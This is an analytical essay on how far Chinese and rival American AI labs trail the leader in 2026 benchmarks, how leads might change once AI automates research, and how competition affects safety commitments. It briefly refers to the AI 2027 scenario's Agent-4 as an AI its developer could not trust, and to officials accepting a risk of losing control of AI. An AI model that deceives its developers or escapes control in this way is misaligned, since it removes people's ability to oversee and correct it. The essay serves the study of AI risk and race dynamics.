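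Half of that 18-point gap came from new tests. On 27 October Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the old version of the index, and the gap between the leader and the best open-weight model grew from 3 points to 12. The new version has harder scientific work, and 60% of it uses private questions or answers. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 34% on a test of scientific research where GPT-6 Astra scored 63%, and 37% on a very hard exam where Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68%. But it beat every other model on one test of work in a computer terminal. The gap then grew by 6 points, mainly because Anthropic released Fable 5.2.

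That October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at about 3%, the lowest on record. On the new Intelligence Index, the best Chinese model scored 21% below the best American one.

Scores from different versions of the index can't be compared, so Artificial Analysis keeps a separate Progress Index to track models over time. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses it to measure the lag in days between each open-weight model and the first public closed model that scored at least as high. On 3 December, Fable 5.2 had 368 points and Kimi K3.1 Pro had 337, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. An 18-point gap on the original index therefore corresponded to a lag of about three months on the Progress Index.

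Raschka's count depends on when a model becomes available. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. But Artificial Analysis had already tested it by 27 October, and using that date reduces the lag to at most 56 days. A model can also match another on the overall index and still be weaker on individual tests. On the very hard exam, Fable 5.1 scored 60% and Kimi scored 37%.

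Tom's Hardware gives a range of three to nine months for the gap. The lower end comes from Mozilla, which estimated in September that open-weight models were three to six months behind. The nine-month figure is a forecast of what the gap might become if American companies make distillation harder, and the article doesn't explain how it was calculated. The article also cites an Epoch AI estimate of six to seven months between Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and Opus 5.5. That estimate is longer than Raschka's three months, probably in large part because GLM-5.3 was 14 points below Kimi K3.1 Pro on the October index.

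| Source | What it measures | Models | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford HAI | User votes, March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 and Dola-Seed 2.0 | 39 points, or 2.7% |
| CAISI | Nine benchmarks, April 2026 | GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 460 points; 8 months |
| CAISI | Benchmarks in hacking, software, science and maths, mid-2026 | GLM-5.2, level with GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| UK AI Security Institute, via NDTV | Performance against earlier closed models, mid-2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4–7 months |
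| Epoch AI | Many benchmarks combined, since 2023 | Best models of each country | 7 months on average (4–14) |
| Artificial Analysis | Nine tests, November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 and Kimi K3.1 Pro | 18 points |
| Raschka | Progress Index, December 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 and Kimi K3.1 Pro | 31 points; 93 days |
| Tom's Hardware | Press estimate and forecast, November 2026 | Chinese models in general | 3–6 months, perhaps growing to 9 |

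### Catching up and falling back

Headlines described China as level with the United States in July 2026 and as falling behind in November, partly because of when companies released their models. Artificial Analysis ranked Kimi K3 third in the world in July but ninth by mid-September, as The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reported. Kimi K3 dropped in the ranking because American companies had released better models.

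A model's lag grows by a day every day until its maker replaces it. If a lab is three months behind when it releases a model and takes six months to release the next one, it will be nine months behind just before that release. Estimates of three and nine months could therefore both be right for the same lab, even if its gap at each release stays the same. A country's lag varies less, because its labs release models at different times.

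This makes trends hard to see. In November 2025 CAISI found that the best new Chinese model was only a modest improvement on an earlier DeepSeek model, and by May 2026 it saw the gap widening. The Decoder pointed out that the gap on Artificial Analysis's index had stayed about the same, while the British institute thought the gap was narrowing. Raschka puts DeepSeek-R1 130 days behind at its release in January 2025, Kimi K3 95 days behind and Kimi K3.1 Pro 64 days behind. These figures suggest slow catching up, but they cover only three models. The size of the gap in early 2025 is also disputed, since Stanford's measure had R1 briefly level with the best American model that February.

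Most estimates based on benchmarks put the American lead over China at three to eight months in 2026. *AI 2027*'s forecast of six months for the middle of the year falls within that range, as does the AI Futures Project's later forecast of three to six months. The lead was well short of the 12 to 24 months that Anthropic hopes for, though the chip shortage may still widen it. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian observes that people keep describing China as catching up even though it has consistently trailed in evaluations.

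### The American labs

*AI 2027* was less accurate about the American companies. When Lifland and Kokotajlo graded its 2025 predictions in February 2026, they replaced its lead of three to nine months with a "0-2 month lead" among the top American companies. They based the new range on judgement, not a calculation, and didn't name the leading company. They didn't grade the gap with China. One reader replied that no company was really in the lead any more, because each was ahead in different areas.

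The race between labs was already close when *AI 2027* came out. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had taken the lead on Epoch AI's index shortly before, at the end of March 2025, and OpenAI regained it with o3 shortly after, on 16 April. The two models were 2.4 points apart, which is within the margin of error. In March 2026, Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI were within 22 points of one another on Arena, so the top model would win about 53% of votes against the lowest of the four.

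The autumn of 2026 gives a better test, because all three leading labs released new models within a few weeks. On 27 October Artificial Analysis had Anthropic's Opus 5.5 on 58 points, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 57 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon on 50. The next day Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place with about 59, although only selected users could try it. Anthropic moved ahead again when it released Fable 5.2 on 9 November, as PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported. On 18 November Artificial Analysis ranked Google's next model, Gemini 4 Neon, third, behind Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra.

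First place had gone from Anthropic to Google and back in under two weeks. Carbon scored higher than anything Anthropic had released before 9 November. If Carbon counts as a public model, Google was 24 days behind Anthropic on 3 December by Raschka's method. That fits the revised range of zero to two months and is far below three months.

The index also combines skills that different labs are good at. In October, Opus 5.5 led three of the nine tests and GPT-6 Astra led two. Anthropic's smaller Sonnet 5.5 and models from Google, Meta and Moonshot led one each. A company slightly behind on the index could still be ahead in the work that matters most for automating research.

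Other American companies were further back. Raschka put Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, 177 days behind in early December. That gap is within *AI 2027*'s original range, and it puts Ergo about three months behind Moonshot. The range therefore fits some American developers quite well, but not the ones close enough to make the leader hurry.

For each of the three leading labs, the closest competitor was American. If Anthropic had stopped releasing better models for two months after Fable 5.2, OpenAI or Google would probably have passed it, but the Chinese lab Moonshot would probably still have been behind. A lab worried only about China would not have had to rule out a pause that short.

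### Models the public can't use

*AI 2027* measures OpenBrain's lead by what it has inside the company, which public rankings can't do. The gap between two companies' internal models is roughly

public lag + time the leader held its model back − time the follower held its model back.

For example, suppose a Chinese model is released three months after a comparable American one. If the American company had kept its model internal for four months before release and the Chinese company for one, the real gap was six months.

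The same problem affects comparisons among American companies. The lead changes often, which suggests that they release models of similar quality, but one of them could still have a much better unreleased model. A reader of the February grading guessed that the public got the best coding models only about a month late, since Anthropic had released Opus 4.6 less than two and a half months after Opus 4.5. That short gap doesn't show what a company had in development, and by late 2026 insiders were worried about much stronger unreleased models at their companies. OpenAI was also limiting GPT-6 Cyber to approved security customers. According to PYMNTS, the model had found 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in Firefox during testing.

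A follower's lag during takeoff may also differ from a three-month lag in 2026. The followers in these measurements could use the leaders' public models and learn from them. They were also competing with companies whose researchers had much less help from AI than OpenBrain's do in 2027.

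## What happens to a lead once AI does the research

Forecasters often expect the gaps between competitors to widen during takeoff. Acceleration alone widens the lead in research progress, as in Kokotajlo's example of two cars. But the lead measured in months grows only if the follower is slower than the leader was at the same stage.

### A simple model

Suppose the leader has made P months' worth of human research on algorithms. Its speed is its progress multiplier, which rises as its AI improves, so call it f(P). A follower has made Q months' worth. When it reaches a point the leader has already passed, its AI is as good as the leader's was then, but it may have fewer chips. It therefore moves at k times the speed the leader had there:

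dP/dt = f(P)

dQ/dt = k × f(Q)

These equations are only an illustration and don't come from any of the forecasts.

If k is 1, the follower repeats the leader's path later, and the lead in months never changes. If k is 0.75, the follower covers in a month what took the leader three quarters of a month, so it loses another quarter of a month every month. Copying works the other way, because it lets the follower skip part of the path. If the follower copies c months of the leader's past work each month, the lead in months, L, changes at the rate

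dL/dt = 1 − k − c.

Stolen weights cut L all at once.

The multiplier doesn't appear in this last equation, so speeding up research, even a thousandfold, doesn't lengthen the lead in months. It increases only the lead in research progress.

The leader can also pause for longer before being caught if the follower is slower. Without copying, the follower needs L/k months to reach the leader's present position, so a rival two months behind would need two months if k were 1 and four if k were 0.5.

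### Two months in *AI 2027*

In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's multiplier rises from 10 in June 2027 to 25 in August. If it rises steadily, it averages 17.5, so OpenBrain's two-month lead in August equals about 35 months of research at the human pace. DeepCent's multiplier in August is 10, the same as OpenBrain's two months earlier. The lead is still two months in October, which is consistent with a k close to 1.

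DeepCent's multiplier measures how good its AI is, not how fast the company moves. Kokotajlo and Lifland calculate every company's multiplier as if it had OpenBrain's staff and compute, because otherwise a company could raise its multiplier by firing people whom AI had made redundant. DeepCent's actual speed is 10 times k.

The table below shows how the two-month lead in August changes at different values of k if DeepCent copies nothing. OpenBrain's multiplier is 50 in September. For October, the table uses 70, Agent-4's multiplier in the slowdown ending.

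| k | Lead in August | Lead in October | Lead in December |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 months (35 months of human research) | 2 months (98 months of human research) | 2 months |
| 0.75 | 2 months (35) | 2.5 months (109) | 3 months |
| 0.5 | 2 months (35) | 3 months (119) | 4 months |

The lead in research progress nearly triples between August and October even if DeepCent keeps pace. Lowering k from 1 to 0.5 increases the October lead in research progress by only about a fifth, but it makes the lead in months 50% longer, which is the measure that matters to a company deciding whether it can stop.

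The AI Futures Project also says that DeepCent moves at half OpenBrain's pace in August, mainly because it has less compute. That can't be a comparison of total speed, because DeepCent's multiplier of 10 and OpenBrain's of 25 would put DeepCent at 40% of OpenBrain's speed even with equal compute. If it means a k of 0.5, OpenBrain's lead should have reached three months by October.

A k of about two thirds fits the story better. The theft of Agent-2 in February leaves DeepCent with an AI almost as good as OpenBrain's, and six months later, in August, DeepCent is two months behind. In the race ending, the lead grows to three months by November. DeepCent falls behind by about a third of a month per month in both periods. This is a rough estimate because the story gives leads in whole months. It may also be too high for the months before August, when a spy was still sending DeepCent algorithmic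 secrets.

### How much fewer chips slow a follower

Kokotajlo and Lifland's estimates of the value of compute allow a separate guess at k. They report an informal poll of six AI safety researchers, whose median answer was that with a tenth of their compute they would work at 60% of their present speed. Research at the leading companies needs more compute than theirs, so Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered the figure to 40%. If every halving of compute has the same proportional effect, a company with half as much compute as the leader would work at

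0.4^(log₁₀ 2) ≈ 0.76

times the leader's speed. With the poll's original answer of 60%, the result would be 0.86.

The figure of 0.76 assumes that the follower has as many researchers as the leader. During takeoff the researchers are AIs, which also need chips to run on. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that 30 times as many researchers would make progress 3 times as fast, which implies that half as many would make progress about 80% as fast. Multiplying 0.76 by 0.80 gives about 0.61. DeepCent has half of OpenBrain's compute, so on these estimates its k should be between 0.6 and 0.76. That range includes the two thirds implied by the story.

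In Dean's forecast for the end of 2027, Google has four fifths as much compute as OpenAI. By the same calculation, its k would be between 0.85 and 0.92, so a one-month lead over it would grow to only about two months during a nine-month takeoff. A Chinese project with half the leader's compute would fall a further two to three and a half months behind over the same period. An American leader should therefore expect to pull away from China faster than from its American competitors, unless the Chinese project copies enough to make up for its shortage of chips.

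Compute also limits how much a leader gains from automating research. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain runs hundreds of thousands of Agent-4 copies, each thinking roughly 50 times as fast as a human, but algorithmic progress speeds up only about 50 times because the company has too little compute for experiments. The same limit explains why the AI Futures Project estimates that 1,000 times as much research talent gives only 25 times the speed.

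A tighter limit on experiments would lower everyone's multiplier, so each month of lead would contain less progress. But it would also make chips more important, so a follower with few of them would fall further behind in months. A project with half the leader's compute would have a k of 0.5 if compute were all that mattered, and 1 if compute didn't matter at all. Someone who thinks Kokotajlo and Lifland underestimate the need for compute should therefore expect a slower takeoff, but also expect China to fall behind faster in calendar time.

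AI could get around part of this limit by choosing better experiments. Lifland told AXRP that unlimited coding labour might raise the multiplier to only about 15, because a company would soon run short of compute to test its ideas. Better research taste, meaning skill at choosing and interpreting experiments, lets a company learn more from the same compute. Kokotajlo and Lifland surveyed eight current and former OpenAI and Google DeepMind staff, and the median answer implied that a company would progress about six times as fast if everyone were as good as its best researcher instead of its median one. They attribute a factor of about three to taste alone.

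Companies could also turn to research that needs fewer chips. The AI Futures Project mentions this as a reason takeoff might be faster than its model predicts. This shift would probably help a Chinese project more than an American one, since the Chinese project has the greater chip shortage.

### When progress slows down

As good ideas become harder to find, each extra year of human research improves an AI less. A follower could then be many years of research behind and still have an AI that was only slightly worse.

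Forecasters often describe these diminishing returns with a number called r, which is how many times the value of an AI's research labour doubles when total research effort doubles. AI that does its own research improves faster and faster if r is above 1, even with no extra chips, but its improvement slows down if r is below 1.

Kokotajlo and Lifland's 2025 forecast implied an r of about 4. Tom Davidson's best guess was 2 in 2022, which he later lowered to 1.2. Erdil and Barnett think r is probably near or below 1 after counting the compute and data that experiments need. They think that if it started higher, it would soon fall below 1, and they expect self-improvement to increase AI's efficiency by less than a factor of ten before slowing.

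Much of this disagreement is about what to measure. Davidson mainly measures how much less compute new algorithms need to match an old result, then doubles his estimate to allow for new abilities. Kokotajlo and Lifland think doubling is not enough, because old algorithms might never have reached some of those abilities with any amount of compute. The objection is reasonable but gives them little basis for a calculation, and they say the disagreement is mainly about intuitions.

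The AI Futures Project has since become less confident that AI would keep speeding itself up. In its *AI 2027* model, each doubling of the multiplier took about 0.7 times as long as the one before. In the median case of its December 2025 model, improvements in research taste alone would make each doubling take 1.2 times as long as the one before. Doublings got faster in 38% of simulations. They sped up at least as much as in *AI 2027* in 17% of all simulations, and in 35% of those in which the superhuman coder arrived in 2027. These figures leave out growth in compute and further improvements in coding, which make takeoff faster in the full model.

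The difference matters a great deal for a lead, because a follower that stays exactly three months behind can end up with AI far behind the leader's or almost level with it. Suppose the leader's multiplier doubles in three months and a follower with a k of 1 is three months behind, so that it starts one doubling behind. If each doubling takes 0.7 times as long as the last, then after five doublings the follower is nearly three doublings behind. If each takes 1.2 times as long, it is only about half a doubling behind.

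Davidson and Houlden of Forethought, a research organisation, expect a fast takeoff but probably not an extreme one. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, they give about a 60% chance that better software would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years into less than one. Their estimate depends on how much full automation initially speeds up research, how r changes, how far software is from its limits and how much adding researchers helps.

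If AI progresses three times as fast as it has recently, a three-month lead equals nine months of progress at the recent rate, and at ten times as fast it equals two and a half years. These figures count all AI progress, including the part that normally comes from added compute, so they aren't directly comparable with the 35 months in *AI 2027*. They suggest that a lead could become several times more valuable even in a takeoff much less dramatic than the one in that scenario.

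If software reaches a limit, followers can catch up completely. In an AI Futures Project example, the cost of training a model as good as GPT-4 halves every year with human researchers. If AI made progress 100 times faster, the cost would halve every 3.65 days, but perhaps only five to ten times before reaching the limit. The leader would get there in 18 to 37 days.

Suppose a follower is two months behind when the leader starts this burst, and the burst lasts 37 days. The follower reaches the limit two months after the leader if k is 1, and about five months after if k is 0.5. The software gap disappears once the follower reaches the limit, but by then the leader has had months alone there, which may be enough time to use its advantage in some other way.

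In September 2027, OpenBrain is close to a smaller limit of this kind, because Agent-4 works so fast that it will soon exhaust what its basic design allows. DeepCent would get a chance to catch up if OpenBrain took a couple of months to find a better design. In the story, OpenBrain finds one quickly enough to keep its lead.

Nobody knows where the final limit is. Kokotajlo and Lifland imagine a multiplier of 1,000,000 by 2035, though they think a limit of 1,000 would barely change the story. GATE, a model from Epoch AI, assumes by default that software can become at most 10,000 times as efficient as it is today, while Davidson's default limit is a trillion times. If GATE's limit is closer to the truth, followers would reach the same limit much sooner.

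### When a large gap slows the follower

So far k has been assumed constant. A lead compounds in a stronger sense if being ahead helps the leader lower its competitors' k, because each month of lead then makes the next one easier to gain.

Lifland told AXRP that two months is "a very wide range" in a fast takeoff. He said a company with much better AI gets more out of every chip, so it could offer its competitors more for their chips than the chips are worth to them. It could also use its AI to lobby the government for help in keeping its lead. A leading American company could get chips in these ways much more easily from other American companies than from China.

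In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, the government forces a similar merger by selling the American competitors' compute to OpenBrain. DeepCent then has a fifth as much compute as OpenBrain, down from half. By the earlier calculation, DeepCent's k falls to between 0.3 and 0.5, and OpenBrain's lead grows by more than half a month every month. Such a merger lengthens the lead over China by concentrating compute, even if no one has a new idea.

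Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, studies compounding between two economies for the research organisation RAND. The model follows the gap in the quality of their AI, x, and the gap in how widely they use it, z. Leaving out hardware limits and the initial head start, its main equations are

dx/dt = λ₁x + βz

dz/dt = ρx + λ₂z

λ₁ is negative if the follower catches up by imitation, and positive if better AI helps the leader improve even faster. λ₂ is negative because the leader eventually runs out of new uses for AI. β measures how much an economy learns from using AI, and ρ how much better AI increases its use. The gap keeps growing if λ₁ is positive. It can also grow when λ₁ is negative, provided that βρ is greater than λ₁λ₂.

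If λ₁ = −0.3 and λ₂ = −0.2, their product is 0.06. The gap then closes if β and ρ are both 0.2, because their product is 0.04, and grows if both are 0.3, because their product is 0.09. A leader can therefore pull away without self-improving AI, just by using AI more and learning from it. In a version of the model where hardware is scarce, it can also do so by spending its extra income on chips and data centres.

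But these gaps may grow slowly. In the example with β and ρ at 0.3, the gap takes about 13 years to double. Sytsma's highest value for λ₁ is 0.5 a year, based on a case in which only the leader automates AI research. Sytsma assumes that software progress becomes four times as fast and that the leader keeps a quarter of the gain while the rest spreads to the follower. That value of λ₁ alone doubles the gap about every 17 months. Even with β and ρ also at their highest values, doubling takes nearly seven months.

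Most of this compounding would come too late to affect a takeoff as short as the one in *AI 2027*. It would matter more in a takeoff lasting several years, as in the slow branch of Dean's story. Sytsma tests wide ranges of values because nobody has measured β or ρ for AI this advanced. The model shows that a lead could become permanent, but not how likely that is.

Sytsma also measures gaps by quality rather than in months. A gap in quality can widen while the follower stays the same number of months behind, as DeepCent does from August to October. A government that saw the gap widen might wrongly conclude that it had gained time to be careful.

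### Signs of compounding in 2026

Kokotajlo wrote in December 2025 that people at Anthropic and OpenAI were reporting that AI had begun to speed up their research. The size of the speedup is hard to establish. METR has struggled to compare developers working with and without AI, because few of them are now willing to work without it.

If the trend in Kokotajlo's August 2026 estimate of coding uplift continued, AI made software engineers at AI companies about 2.7 times as productive by December. Research speeds up less than coding because coding is only part of it. Kokotajlo and Lifland have guessed how much research would speed up if coding were 100 times faster. If small gains follow the same curve, a 2.7-fold coding speedup makes research about 1.4 times as fast.

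At that level, a lead matters only a little more than it would without AI. A two-month lead amounts to less than three months of human research, compared with about 35 months in *AI 2027*. A company two months behind on the same path would have a multiplier of 1.34, so its research would be about 6% slower than the leader's. The gap would grow by only two or three days of human research each month, a difference too small for any public benchmark to detect.

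A lab's figures on its own automated research can't show whether leads are compounding, because its competitors may be speeding up just as much. Evidence of compounding would have to come from comparable figures from several labs, or from leads that kept growing when measured in months. Leads did not keep growing in 2026. The top American labs repeatedly overtook one another, and Moonshot's latest model was fewer days behind at release than the one before it.

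These results count against the idea that compounding has already begun to separate the labs, at least in their released models. They are much weaker evidence about takeoff, because we would expect a close race at a multiplier of 1.4 even if *AI 2027* were right about what happens at a multiplier of 25.

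## Whether closer competition reduces safety work

The race in *AI 2027* depends on the premise that a developer with a rival close behind will be less careful than one with a comfortable lead. Researchers have formally modelled this premise for more than a decade. In 2026 the leading companies also had to choose publicly between caution and speed.

### A lead that pays for caution

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete precautions). The team with the highest c − s wins, so taking more precautions lowers a team's chance of winning. The winner's AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

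A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins and its AI works, 1 − e if another team's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever caused it. The enmity between teams, e, ranges from 0, where no team minds who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and his colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own choice.

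Suppose that every team knows the others' capabilities and that the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can win only by going just below s − Δ, which gives it a payoff of about s − Δ. Letting the leader win gives it (1 − e)s. Cutting safety to win is therefore worthwhile if

s − Δ > (1 − e)s, which is the same as s > Δ/e.

The leader avoids this by setting its safety at Δ/e, or at 1 if its lead is larger than e.

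With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60%. The second team could win by lowering its safety to 0.2, but its payoff is 0.2 either way. A lead of 0.1 raises the chance of disaster to 80%, while a lead of 0.5 lets the leader choose complete safety. In this version of the model, risk rises steadily as the lead shrinks.

The e in the formula comes from the second team's decision, so a leader with no ill will toward its rival still has to hurry if the rival would hate to lose. The leader also uses its whole lead for caution, since its safety level is exactly Δ above the level the second team would have to drop to in order to win. Kokotajlo's audience expected a real company to use only a third of its lead this way.

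Armstrong and his colleagues gave every team the same enmity, but the reasoning also works when enmities differ. The rival with the lowest ratio of lead to enmity then limits the leader. In an invented example, an American competitor is one month behind with an enmity of 0.2, and a Chinese project is six months behind with an enmity of 1. The ratios are 5 and 6, so the American competitor is the limit even though it is much friendlier. If it were two months behind, its ratio would be 10 and the Chinese project would be the limit instead. A close domestic competitor can therefore matter as much as a more hostile foreign one that is further behind.

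The model doesn't include time, so it doesn't show whether a lead in months or a lead in research progress matters more. If safety work takes calendar time, the leader can use only its lead in months. If AI can do safety research as fast as it does other research, the lead in research progress matters more. But the leader can use that lead for safety only if it trusts the AI doing the work, and OpenBrain had reason not to trust Agent-4.

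### More teams, more hatred, more information

Armstrong and colleagues studied races in general by drawing each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. When μ is high, skill decides the race and cutting corners helps little. The table uses their formulas with μ set to 2.

| Teams | Enmity | Disaster risk if no team knows any capability | If each team knows only its own | If every team knows all of them |
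|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Adding teams increases the danger here, mostly by making a close second more likely. When all capabilities are public, the average gap between the top two is μ/(n + 1) for n teams, so going from two teams to five halves it. For a given gap, a third or fourth team doesn't change the danger. But when teams know only their own capability, adding teams can reduce the danger if skill matters enough, because weak teams take most of the risks and become less likely to win.

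*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about crowded races using a different model, in which dividing an industry's fixed resources among more firms shifts those resources towards speed.

Lower enmity reduces risk in every version of the model. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) applies the model to a promise by AI companies to share extremely large profits. Such a promise would lower enmity by making losing less painful. With two teams whose capabilities are public, halving enmity from 1 to 0.5 cuts the risk from 42% to 23%.

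Armstrong and his colleagues were surprised to find that teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, because they then have no close rival to react to. But the teams in this model choose once and can't make deals, which weakens the apparent case against publishing progress. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* summarises a model by Fudenberg and Koh (2026) in which two firms keep choosing how fast to advance while sharing the risk of disaster. Hidden capabilities make it harder for these firms to sustain a slower pace, presumably because neither can tell whether the other is cheating. Endless racing is possible in this model when the risk is low, but not when it is high.

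AI companies are between these cases. They can test each other's public models within hours, but they have to guess about the internal ones. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models this as a lag before rivals see a firm's new capabilities.

### Followers with little to lose

In the version with public capabilities, a team that is far behind doesn't affect the outcome, because the most capable team always wins. Real races are less predictable, and a follower with a small chance of winning may accept large risks to improve its odds.

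*To regulate or not* (2019) uses another kind of model, in which developers choose each round whether to follow safety precautions. Skipping them avoids their cost and lets a developer move faster, but risks a disaster that harms only that developer. Faster developers can benefit before anyone finishes the race. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) divides the market in proportion to speed, so a developer 1.5 times as fast as its only competitor would get 60% of it.

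*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which people played a game of this kind, which lasted at least five rounds and then ended at random. Players were more likely to choose unsafe development when they had fallen behind. They also responded to opponents who took risks and tended to continue as they had begun. The experimenters had predicted that players would behave differently when the maximum risk from unsafe play was 90% instead of 60%, and that people with a taste for risk would play unsafe more often, but they found no significant effect of either.

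Some arithmetic shows why trailing players might do this. Suppose safe play moves a player forward by one step and unsafe play by one and a half, as in the version of the game that *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes. A player one step behind a careful opponent needs three unsafe rounds to get in front. Suppose those rounds carry a 36% risk of losing everything. If the player would otherwise finish with earnings of A and no prize, gambling on a prize of B pays when

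0.64 × (A + B) > A,

so any prize worth more than about 56% of those earnings is enough. The leader would win anyway by playing safe, so it would be taking the same risk for nothing.

The experiment is modest evidence about AI companies. The result about falling behind was not one of the experimenters' two preregistered predictions, and players could lose only their own winnings, whereas an AI disaster could hurt everyone. *Humans Are More Diverse* also found that language models play more extreme strategies than people do, so simulated players would be a poor substitute for real ones.

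A model of two countries allows for both a lead and an uncertain result. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), if both countries hold back, the one in front wins with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−Δ/σ)),

where Δ is its lead and σ measures how unpredictable the technology is. A country that races lowers its safety from 1 to 0.85 and gains a boost of 0.15/σ. Winning safely is worth 1 and losing safely is worth 1 − W, so W is the advantage of coming first.

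The table shows an example with a lead of 0.3 and a σ of 0.1. In this example, the boost is added to the racer's relative lead, the other country holds back, and racing brings a 15% chance of a disaster that leaves both countries with nothing.

| Position | Chance of winning if it holds back | Chance of winning if it races | Payoff when W is 0.9: hold back / race | Payoff when W is 0.4: hold back / race |
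|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead by 0.3 | 95% | 99% | 0.96 / 0.84 | 0.98 / 0.85 |
| Level | 50% | 82% | 0.55 / 0.71 | 0.80 / 0.79 |
| Behind by 0.3 | 5% | 18% | 0.14 / 0.22 | 0.62 / 0.57 |

When the loser would lose almost everything, a country that is level or behind does better by racing, while the leader does better by holding back. The leader stops wanting to race once its lead passes about 0.13, but the follower keeps racing until it is about 0.5 behind. When the loser would lose less, countries in all three positions do better by holding back, so self-interest could lead them to a moratorium.

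The leader behaves most dangerously when the gap is narrow, but a wider gap can leave one country careful and the other reckless. That may still be an improvement, because the reckless country is less likely to win. But it helps little if a follower's failed attempt could itself cause a disaster. The leader might then decide that its own caution achieves little and start racing too.

The effect of closer competition on safety work depends heavily on how bad governments think losing would be. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if they found falling behind a rival unacceptable. In the example above, the follower accepts a 15% risk.

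A developer may also race because it cares about safety. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) assumes that developers learn about safety over time, so the chance of a safe AI after a wait of τ is 1 − exp(−λτ). If λ were 0.5 a year, that chance would be 39% after one year and 63% after two. Both developers would gain from waiting, but one that believes its AI would be safer than its rival's has an extra reason to finish first. The paper calls this the Saviour's Trap. Both developers can hold this belief at once. More money for safety research could make the trap worse by giving a developer good grounds for the belief.

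### Promises that depend on rivals

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), drawing on work by Askell and colleagues, describes safety under competition as a collective action problem. One company reduces its testing to release sooner, and the others follow. Their order barely changes, but they all invest less in safety than they would like. A company that expects this has reason to make promises that apply only if its competitors are careful too.

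Anthropic used to promise more than that. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company had originally committed to pause if it couldn't put those safeguards in place in time.

In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy. Semafor reported that an Anthropic executive, whom PC Gamer identified as Jared Kaplan, saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead." The version that took effect in July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following" the recommendations "unilaterally." It argues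 that if careful developers paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace."

An appendix sets out what Anthropic will do in particular competitive situations. If Anthropic has or is about to have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development as long as necessary to make a strong case that the model is safe, "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead." If every competitor with such a model can show that it has contained the risk, Anthropic will contain it at least as well, delaying if necessary. If a single competitor finds a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost, Anthropic will try to match it but won't necessarily delay.

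The first promise is close to the rule in Armstrong's model, because under both a company is as careful as its lead allows. But the appendix contains no promise to delay when a rival is both close and careless. OpenBrain's leaders believed they faced that kind of rival when they voted in October 2027. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in cases the appendix doesn't cover, so the decision would depend on the company's judgement at the time.

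This part of the policy may already matter. Anthropic generally counts a model as highly capable once it could replace the company's research staff, or once AI has helped to double the pace of progress. Doubling means fitting two years of ordinary progress into one, so in the policy's example, effective compute would grow 81-fold in a year instead of 9-fold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told American regulators on 10 November that it had met this threshold, judging by its overall progress and what it expected from future models. Anthropic did not think its newest released model had met it, but was unsure.

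METR's outside assessment, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), found it plausible that the company's models had crossed the threshold by mid-July, although most of the researchers involved at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not. With OpenAI and Google no more than a month or two behind, Anthropic could hardly have clear evidence that nobody else would soon have a comparable model, so its promise to delay while in the lead probably doesn't bind it.

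By contrast, OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards before the company deploys a model with dangerous capabilities, but allows for exceptions. If another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements." OpenAI says it would first confirm that the risks had changed, then announce the adjustment and check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall danger. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause when it appeared. In May, OpenAI (2026) still called the framework the foundation of its approach to severe risks. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that the company was rewriting the framework by August, so the clause may not last.

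These clauses are good evidence that companies see careless rivals as a reason to be less careful themselves, but weaker evidence of how they behave, since companies write such policies partly to keep their options open. In July, Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared, in which it paused while others continued with weak protections, had not yet arisen.

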